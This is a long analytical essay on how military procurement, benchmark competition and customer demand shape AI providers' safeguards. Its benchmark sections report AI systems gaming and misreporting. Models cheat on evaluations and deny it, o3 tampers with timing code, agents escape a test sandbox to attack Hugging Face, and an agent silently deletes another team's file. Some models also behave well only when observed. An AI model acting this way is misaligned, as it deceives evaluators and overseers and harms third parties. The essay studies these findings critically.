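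A month later, the D.C. Circuit majority instead held that the Pentagon could reasonably treat Anthropic as a risk because the company refused to allow the two uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted models might shut down during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

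Katsas's concern is more convincing as a worry about refusals Anthropic has trained into Claude than as one about Anthropic switching Claude off remotely. A model could refuse an order at a critical moment, and testing might not reveal this. But the two limits in dispute were contract clauses, and removing them would not have changed what Claude refuses. Other providers' models can refuse too, which may be why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for minimal refusal rates.

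The two courts were judging different government actions under different laws. Only the San Francisco case covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond the military's own systems. One could hold that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier from its own systems but may not stop a tyre manufacturer that also sells to the army from using Claude for its payroll. But the courts did disagree on whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

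The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. According to MeriTalk, it keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain and prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Lin's ruling blocked the wider bans, so other federal agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for unrelated work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

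### Who should set limits on lawful force

If an AI company could decide which lawful operations its products may support, it would gain influence over national defence without having to answer to the public for it. Voters can remove the government that commands the armed forces, but they can't remove a company's chief executive. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that she was worried about private companies gaining this kind of power in war.

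Another objection to Anthropic's limits is that they could delay the military's response to an emergency, such as an approaching missile. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration, but the problem he describes is real.

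Anthropic did not dispute that the government makes military decisions. It claimed the right not to supply its product for two purposes, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. A surgeon who declines to perform a lawful operation doesn't prevent the patient from having it elsewhere, and Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors.

The limit on autonomous weapons can also be seen as a judgment about product safety. A manufacturer may know from its own testing that a component fails under certain conditions, and customers normally want to hear this. Customers can still do their own tests and reach a different conclusion. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend this way, because Anthropic was also objecting to what the law allows. Its best argument for that limit is that legislatures often take years to respond to new technology, and that a company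 needn't help the government exploit the gap in the law in the meantime.

The government's right to decide what force is lawful and a company's right to refuse to supply the military can usually coexist. They conflict when the military has no good alternative supplier, because one company's refusal then works much like a veto. If every leading provider refused, the public might reasonably object that a few companies were setting defence policy together.

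But if the Pentagon puts the "any lawful purpose" clause in every contract, a provider that wants any additional limit can't sell to it. The government would have the strongest case for compelling a company if it had no other supplier and used a law that Congress had passed for that purpose. The Defense Production Act, which was designed to obtain essential supplies, comes closer to being such a law than the supply-chain laws, which exist to keep dangerous products out. It is unclear, however, whether the Act can force a company to drop its limits on how customers use its product.

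### A customer that can punish

If the Pentagon had been an ordinary customer, it could only have stopped buying from Anthropic, and Anthropic would have risked at most $100 million a year by refusing its demand. But Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's annual value.

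Most of this loss would have come from other customers. More than 100 companies contacted Anthropic about the measures, and many were afraid of what might happen if they kept using Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. These customers were worried about losing government business and had not decided that they wanted a model with fewer restrictions.

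Lin distinguished the government's contractual power, which it uses to end a contract or choose another supplier, from its sovereign power, which it uses to regulate the conduct of others. She found that the government had used its sovereign power against Anthropic, partly because Hegseth's order reached far beyond the government's own purchases. She also concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to influence other AI companies and contractors.

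An example like this can influence other companies even if a court later overturns it. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company considering a new limit on military use now has to weigh this risk as well as the lost sale.

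This makes it harder to tell why a provider loosened its terms. OpenAI may have accepted the Pentagon's terms because it wanted the contract, agreed with them, feared the same treatment as Anthropic, or some combination of these. It had been negotiating before the measures against Anthropic took effect, and Altman said he was trying to "de-escalate" the dispute. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, but kept the last two when the Pentagon threatened it.

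The Pentagon also continued to use ordinary purchasing to shape models. On 20 October 2026, it issued templates and standard contract language to carry out Trump's order that federal agencies buy only "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that suppliers must provide enough information for the department to judge whether their models comply. The guidance concerns what models tell their users and is separate from the any-lawful-use policy.

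Some of these requirements could make models safer. Trump's order requires models to give truthful answers and to acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete, which most customers would want. The ban on answers that favour "ideological dogmas" is less clear, and a cautious supplier might remove a reasonable refusal for fear of being accused of bias. But a supplier that dislikes the requirements can decline the contract and lose only the government's business.

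### Intelligence agencies and other countries

The NSA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April 2026, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had designated Anthropic a risk only a month earlier. Mythos was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the NSA had a strong reason to want it. A provider can more easily keep its limits on use when the government badly needs its model.

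A provider also has less to fear from a foreign military. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. The following month, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Israel could move its data to another company, but it could not damage Microsoft's business with other customers as much as the US government could.

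Laws outside the United States often leave governments and their suppliers to decide how militaries use AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European armed forces remain subject to other laws, including the laws of war, but a contract with a provider may be one of the few documents that set specific limits on how they use a general-purpose model.

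Militaries that use models with public weights can avoid negotiating with the developer. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions linked to the army, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited this, but Meta had no way to take back the copy the researchers already had.

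## Benchmark-led buying and the pressure to release sooner

Few buyers can bargain with a provider as the Pentagon did. Most choose among the models on sale, often using published test scores to compare them. A provider whose model falls behind in those comparisons has a reason to release its next one sooner, and it can save time by doing less safety testing.

### How scores enter a purchase

Providers usually launch a model with benchmark scores for it and its rivals. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with results on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law and accounting. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

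Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 such tasks a month, and each failure costs $30 in staff time to fix. If the models failed as often on the company's tasks as on the benchmark, Opus 4.5 would fail 4,040 and GPT-5.2 would fail 2,910, so switching would save $33,900 a month. If the switch cost $20,000 in engineering and checks, the company would recover that in under three weeks.

On the same figures, a short delay is much less dangerous to a provider than a long one. If Anthropic could match GPT-5.2 within two weeks, waiting would cost the customer about $17,000, which is less than the cost of switching. If Anthropic needed three months, waiting would cost about $102,000. But switching costs almost nothing for a customer already connected to several providers' models, so even a two-week delay can be reason enough to switch.

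People inside OpenAI disagreed about how quickly customers would leave. A former researcher told Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, that Google overtaking OpenAI in raw performance would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling models to developers. An employee quoted in the same article was not worried that customers would suddenly leave en masse. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how much people like a model. Awan and colleagues found that users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were about equally satisfied, although the services' benchmark scores differed widely.

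Safety results rarely appear in the tables that compare rival models' capabilities. According to Kahn's account of the GPT-5.2 launch, OpenAI compared the model's capabilities with those of competitors' models, but compared its answers to users in mental health crises with those of OpenAI's own earlier models. Providers mostly write their own safety tests, so a buyer can't compare one company's 95% with another's 97%. Publishing the test questions would make comparison easier, but it would also let providers train on them and, for weapons questions, might help attackers. Buyers also have little reason to ask for comparable safety results when the harm would fall on someone else.

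### How providers tuned models for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a score for each model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. Leaving ties aside, a model with score R_A should beat one with score R_B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

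*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons and found that the Arena let a few large providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if the versions tested are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. With that margin of error, a provider that entered 27 identical copies and published the best score would overstate the model's score by about 20 points on average.

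Real versions differ, so the gain can be larger. Two versions of a bigger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. How much larger is unclear from the paper's simulations, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Most of the team worked for Cohere, a smaller provider with its own models in the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome.

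An advantage that comes from luck should fade as new votes come in, but a version that suits Arena voters keeps its advantage. Singh and colleagues also showed that a provider can train a model to suit those voters. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Meta's highest-ranked Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model developers could download.

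This kind of tuning can weaken safeguards without anyone deciding to. Ethical refusals won only 8% of Arena comparisons in Pasch's data, so a provider that picks the top scorer among 27 versions will tend to get one that refuses less. Whether this happened with Llama 4 is unknown.

### Benchmarks in late 2026

By the end of 2025, some benchmarks no longer separated the leading models. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 scored 99% on a mathematics competition where Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's own GPT-5.1 Codex each scored 96%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also tied on an average of ten benchmarks.

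Cheating has since become a more serious problem. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating by agents already makes evaluation harder. Also in July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers.

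An evaluator who notices the cheating can correct for it. OpenAI's report on its o3 model describes a test that required the model to speed up a piece of software. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 instead tampered with the code that measured the software's speed. METR, which ran the test, counted successful cheating as failure. A buyer who sees only a raw score may reward the model that cheats best.

Detecting when a model has cheated on a test takes time, because someone has to examine what the model did as well as its score. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave well only while an evaluator is watching. New models therefore need more careful testing than GPT-4 did, but competition gives providers reasons to finish sooner.

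### A safety score for buyers

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

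The tracker also measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. These are its results for three new models.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chemical-weapons attempts that succeeded | Biological-weapons attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

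The cheating column is the most likely to influence a purchase, because the buyer suffers when an agent fakes its work. The weapons columns mostly concern other people's safety, and their small percentages can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 25% chance of getting through GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and about a 69% chance with Gemini 4 Neon's.

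A company could exclude every model that cheats in more than 10% of runs, then choose among the rest on capability and price. It would have to check each model separately, because models from the same provider can fall on either side of that limit. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%. Rankings also depend on which risk is tested. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting the hidden instructions used in prompt injection.

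Small differences between models' scores mean little. Faisal puts Opus 5.5's cheating rate between 1.2% and 7.8%, so its rank is uncertain, though it clearly cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test questions secret to keep them out of training data. But if sales came to depend on the tracker, providers would have the same reason to tune for it as they had for the Arena.

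Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that providers will compete on safety in a "race to the top", according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker was days old in early December, too new to have had a visible effect on purchases.

### Launches with little time for testing

Complaints about haste at OpenAI go back at least to May 2024, when its head of alignment, Jan Leike, resigned. He said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. That month OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main risk tests of the model into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

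In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of o3 had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that one called this "reckless". OpenAI says METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days.

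| OpenAI model | Launch | Reported time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week for OpenAI's main risk tests |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | About ten days for METR |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About a week for METR, on an earlier version |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under a week for some testers; 15 days for METR, on earlier versions |

The drop from six months to a few days was probably smaller than it looks, because the six-month figure covers a whole testing period and some of the others cover only one outside group's share. METR's time did not shrink steadily either. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR still thought its time with o3 was short and expected that more effort would have revealed greater capabilities. With the o1 models, METR could not confidently set an upper limit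 on their capabilities.

OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible for tests that only need to be run, but it doesn't answer the criticism that OpenAI hadn't fully kept its promise to check whether extra training could make its models dangerous, for example by improving their help with biological weapons. According to The Decoder, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Sources also objected that testers often received unfinished versions. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones, and it wrote in its report on o3 that outside assessors received the launch candidates too.

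All these day counts concern OpenAI, perhaps because its staff and testers talked and METR published details. Other companies also hurried, but in ways that are harder to measure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a safety report, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July without one. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it meant customers had to choose a model before they could read the results.

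### Safety frameworks that allow for rivals

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Some also take competitors' actions into account.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in the same update OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

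Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its promise not to train or release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. As Time magazine described it, the new policy commits the company to delay development only if it considers itself the leader of the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors kept going.

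This makes some sense, because if a dangerous model is already on sale, withholding a similar one protects few people and sends customers to the less careful provider. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival has changed the risks, when it may be losing sales to that rival. If two companies adopted Anthropic's rule and each believed the other was ahead, neither would ever have to stop. Under either clause, customers who keep one careless provider in business can also give the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

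### Releases that providers held back or withdrew

Developers sometimes limit a model's release despite competitive pressure. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair flaws before such models became common.

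Anthropic gave up sales by holding back its best model, which is good evidence that a provider can resist demand. The sacrifice is hard to measure because holding a model back as too powerful is also good publicity, and a company short of computing power may not be able to serve everyone anyway. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with wide blocks.

On 12 June, the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and the less restricted version of the same model for 19 days. The withdrawal offers a rough test of how much business a delay loses. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the following quarter, so a short absence evidently did not drive most of its customers away for good. That figure may overstate the recovery, because the withdrawal may have depressed revenue in the earlier quarter. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models in the meantime,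 an option that a provider with only one good model could not offer.

A government that tests every provider's models before release could reduce the advantage of releasing models sooner. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in the summer of 2026 but decided not to publish it. Customers therefore can't tell how much assurance a test under that framework gives them.

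### Who or what causes the haste

Pressure from rivals, customers and investors is hard to separate, because a rival's new model worries a provider partly because customers and investors may prefer it. Still, each pressure should produce a different pattern. If customers are the main cause of earlier releases, a provider is likely to speed up after it loses users or contracts, and mainly in the products they are leaving. A provider that wants prestige is likely to time its launches around rivals' announcements and pursue high rankings even for products that earn little. Pressure from investors should be strongest when a company needs to raise money.

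Rivalry and prestige seem to explain the timing of GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Customers had no obvious need for it on that date, though drawing attention away from Google could win OpenAI new customers. Evidence that OpenAI had promised a large customer the model by mid-May would change this judgement.

Prestige also explains Meta's 27 Arena entries better than sales do. Anyone could download Llama 4 for free, so Meta had little direct revenue to lose. But it wanted developers to build on its models, and a high ranking could attract them. If Meta's internal messages showed that companies had been choosing models by Arena rank, customer demand would be more to blame.

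The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI with o3. That supports rivalry as the immediate cause, but the sources did not mention lost contracts. Sales reports from that spring could show whether customers were leaving. No comparable account explains why METR got GPT-4.5 so late, and poor planning may have caused the delay.

There is stronger evidence that customers and investors prompted the "code red" that Altman declared at OpenAI on 1 December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3. Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn, while visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen in November. Kahn and colleagues also cite Menlo Ventures' estimate that OpenAI's share of the business market had dropped to 27%, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to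 Fortune (2025). Customers were moving to a capable model that Google had built into its other products, but these figures give no evidence that they wanted weaker safeguards.

The code red is weaker evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2 than its name suggests. The model came out ten days after Altman's memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. But OpenAI said selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, which would mean it existed before the memo. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red had helped the release but hadn't set its date. A company can still launch a finished model before completing its safety tests, so the dates don't rule out a rushed launch.

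Reports of the memo describe a change of priorities but do not mention shorter safety tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) says OpenAI shifted resources to ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents. Delaying agents may have reduced some risks for a while.

Dated launch plans would be the most useful evidence in all these cases. Rivalry would be the better explanation if a provider brought a launch forward after a rival's announcement but before any users had left, and customer pressure would be if the provider did so after a large customer threatened to leave. The plans would also need to show which safety tests the provider had scheduled and which it dropped, since a company can launch sooner by cutting features or marketing without cutting tests.

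## Providers' claims that customers made them loosen safeguards

Providers rarely publish the internal plans that would show why they changed a safeguard, but they sometimes explain a change publicly by saying that users wanted it.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems. He said new tools now allowed OpenAI to relax most of the restrictions safely, and that verified adults could get erotica from about December. He added that ChatGPT would act like a friend for users who wanted one, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions.

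Two months earlier, Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he counted such an avatar among the things that could "juice growth" but conflict with the company's long-term goals. Written erotica differs from an avatar, and OpenAI had already relaxed its rules on sexual content in February. Still, the interview shows that OpenAI knew such features would be popular and thought it could do without them.

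OpenAI never launched the adult mode. It missed the December date, and in early March 2026 it postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied.

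Several groups opposed Altman's promise. Futurism reported that it had surprised many of OpenAI's own staff and executives. All eight members of the company's council on wellbeing and AI warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which engineers found hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

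### Statements from other companies

Anthropic has also linked changes to customer feedback. After protests over Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." In September 2026, Anthropic presented Fable 5.1's narrower filters as a response to "feedback we've received from customers".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a spring 2025 interview that the average American has fewer than three friends and "has demand for meaningfully more" (quoted in Marcus, 2025). He was explaining why people might want AI companions, not why Meta had loosened a particular safeguard.

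xAI's products show the same kind of demand at work. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok animated companions, including Ani, an anime character with a sexual mode. Euronews (2025) reports that it was also hiring an engineer for "waifus", fictional characters who become romantic partners.

Four questions help test whether customer demand explains a change in safeguards: did customers ask for it, would many have left without it, could the provider have met the demand more safely, and had the provider created the demand itself?

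### Whether customers asked, and whether they would have left

Some of OpenAI's customers did ask for a "grown up mode". It was among the eight common themes Altman listed after inviting requests for 2025 in December 2024, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman reveals your biggest requests for OpenAI in 2025*. But he asked on X, whose users are not typical of ChatGPT's. When he did the same a year earlier, the answers included more control over ChatGPT's "wokeness", which The Decoder's *Here's what users want from ChatGPT in 2024* described as unsurprising given where he had asked. A "grown up mode" could also mean swearing or violent fiction.

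The people who wanted GPT-4o back were another likely audience. Almost 6,000 had signed a petition to keep it, and some described romantic relationships with it. In *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal" and might be trying to show these users that it was listening. But they had mostly asked for a familiar model, which OpenAI had already restored.

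Anthropic's customers had made a more specific request, since they could point to harmless questions that Fable 5 had blocked. Zuckerberg's evidence is much weaker, because wanting more friends is different from asking for artificial ones. According to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*, he also said that society had yet to find the value in AI girlfriends and therapists, which sounds more like predicting demand than responding to it.

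There is little sign that many customers would have left if providers had kept their safeguards. Storyboard18 reports that Grok's downloads and in-app spending jumped after xAI added sexual features, so permissiveness can attract buyers. But Grok was still a minor service in Zou's survey almost a year later. By Momentic's count, ChatGPT's share of visits to the largest chatbots rose slightly in the six months after OpenAI shelved its adult mode.

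That count leaves out specialist services, where many people who want erotica probably go. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms took 14.5% of a market once dominated by the subscription site OnlyFans, up from 1.5% a year earlier. So there is demand, but people can satisfy it elsewhere and keep using ChatGPT for everything else. OpenAI's remark about "a higher priority for more users" also suggests it didn't expect large numbers of users to leave.

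Anthropic's position is less certain. Its revenue kept growing in the summer of 2026 despite the broad biology filter, but few of its customers are biologists, so losing the biologists would barely affect total revenue.

### Safer ways to meet the demand

OpenAI planned to limit its adult mode to text, which would have avoided explicit images and video, but keeping minors out was harder. OpenAI estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and at one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have given millions of them access to the mode. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

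OpenAI could have misclassified fewer minors as adults by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but more adults would then have been locked out until they proved their age. It could also have required an identity document from everyone who wanted erotica. Altman had already called ID checks "a worthy tradeoff" in some cases, despite the loss of privacy, and anyone who found the check too intrusive would have lost only this feature.

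An ID check doesn't prevent emotional dependence in adults. ChatGPT could meet part of the demand with less of that risk by writing erotic stories without playing the user's lover. This would disappoint people who want a partner, and nobody has shown how much safer it would be.

xAI had safer options as well. Users told The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that Musk's chatbots lacked some of the sexual limits of other companion apps, such as Nomi AI, which blocks some extreme material. A company can evidently sell a companion with tighter limits.

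Grok's image tools did more harm to people who weren't using them, because users undressed real women in photographs. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire", 2% of whom appeared to be minors, according to DW. After several governments pressured it, xAI limited image creation to paying subscribers and blocked such images of real people in places where they are illegal. It could have blocked such images of real people everywhere from the start and still let users make erotic pictures of invented characters.

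Anthropic found safer ways to satisfy many of its customers, by retraining its classifiers and vetting specialists. But it wrote in August that it had known the original biology filter "would be frustrating for legitimate biology users", so it had itself created much of the demand for a narrower filter.

### Whether producers create the wants they satisfy

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith questioned the usual defence of making more goods, that they satisfy people's wants, when the producer caused those wants. Companies can create wants by advertising, and people also come to want what they see others enjoy. In a passage quoted by Mises Daily's *Galbraith Was Right About Advertising*, he wrote, "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

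Galbraith imagined demons that give a man a passion each morning for silk shirts or orange squash. If he did nothing to bring the demons on, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he raised them himself, and each shirt stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* points out that he did not object to strange wants as such and allowed that there was "an admirable case" for satisfying even those with immoral origins.

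Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most of the comforts of civilisation if nobody produced them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Literature is valuable, he argued, even though people love novels only because writers have produced some. He also argued that each producer is only one of many influences on a person's tastes and cannot determine them. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* gives the iPhone as a modern case, since few people wanted one until Apple showed it to them.

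Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't determine its worth. Someone who had never thought of a chatbot companion before seeing an advertisement may still be better off with one. Providers also didn't create loneliness or the love of praise, which are much older than chatbots.

Galbraith's analogy of demons nevertheless fits some AI companions better than it fits silk shirts, because a companion can persuade its user to come back. One user told The New York Times that Ani "starts implying that she loves you", and MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds* quotes a description of the character as "codependent". Another user, who talks with Ani daily, gives xAI employees feedback in a private group chat. If xAI relies on such users, the people most attached to the current version will have the most influence over the next one. The many competing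 influences Hayek described may also matter less to a lonely person who talks to one company's product every evening.

Flattery can develop in a similar way. Users already liked praise when OpenAI added their ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025, but the training probably made the model flatter them more than anyone had asked for. A company could then cite users' fondness for the model as demand, even though its own training had helped create that fondness.

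A provider could check how much of the demand it had created by asking volunteers to spend a month using a companion that doesn't claim to love them, then letting them choose between that version and the original. If most wanted the declarations of love back, that would support Hayek's view. If most no longer missed them, the product had probably been sustaining their desire for them.

OpenAI has already written a rule of this kind for teenagers. Its teen version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, considers the launch an admission that OpenAI could also switch off harmful features for adults but chooses not to. This goes too far, since adults can reasonably want things that are unsuitable for a 13-year-old. OpenAI's control is also imperfect, as Dupré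 (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media found the promised guardrails were not working properly. But the rule shows that an affectionate manner is partly the provider's choice, whatever customers want.

### Demand as an excuse

Demand can explain a decision without justifying it. A bartender who keeps serving a man holding car keys can truthfully say that the man asked and paid for the drinks, but that doesn't show that the bartender was right to serve him. If the man then runs someone over, he is gravely to blame, but his blame doesn't reduce the bartender's.

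Compensation works differently, because the total is fixed. If the victim loses $100,000 and the driver pays $70,000, only $30,000 remains for the bar to pay. If blame were divided the same way, a provider could reduce its share by finding more customers, and one with a million customers would bear almost none.

That other companies already sell erotic chatbots is a weak defense for OpenAI, because ChatGPT would have offered erotica in an app that hundreds of millions of people already use, including many who would never have looked for a specialist service. Participants in laboratory markets also excused harmful deals by saying that someone else would make them.

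Customer demand is evidence that a change would benefit people, and an adult who understands a risk to himself can accept it. Demand justifies much less when the risk falls on a child who gets past the age check or a woman whose photograph someone has altered. In his October post, Altman said that new tools had made the change safe. His case depended on whether that was true, and OpenAI's own advisers had serious doubts. In its June apology, Anthropic described the tradeoff as its own mistake.

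### Freedom and influence

Providers can defend looser safeguards better by appealing to adults' freedom than by citing popularity. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published a month before his post, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI wanted to extend freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". He argued that an adult who asks for flirtatious talk should get it, and that a novelist should get help with a story that depicts a suicide. When critics attacked the plan for erotica, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

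If adults are entitled to decide what they read, that right doesn't depend on how many of them want it, so a provider that holds this principle should keep to it even when it brings in no money. OpenAI's record is mixed. It loosened its rules on erotica before the publicity of October 2025, but dropped the adult mode after investors questioned its financial return.

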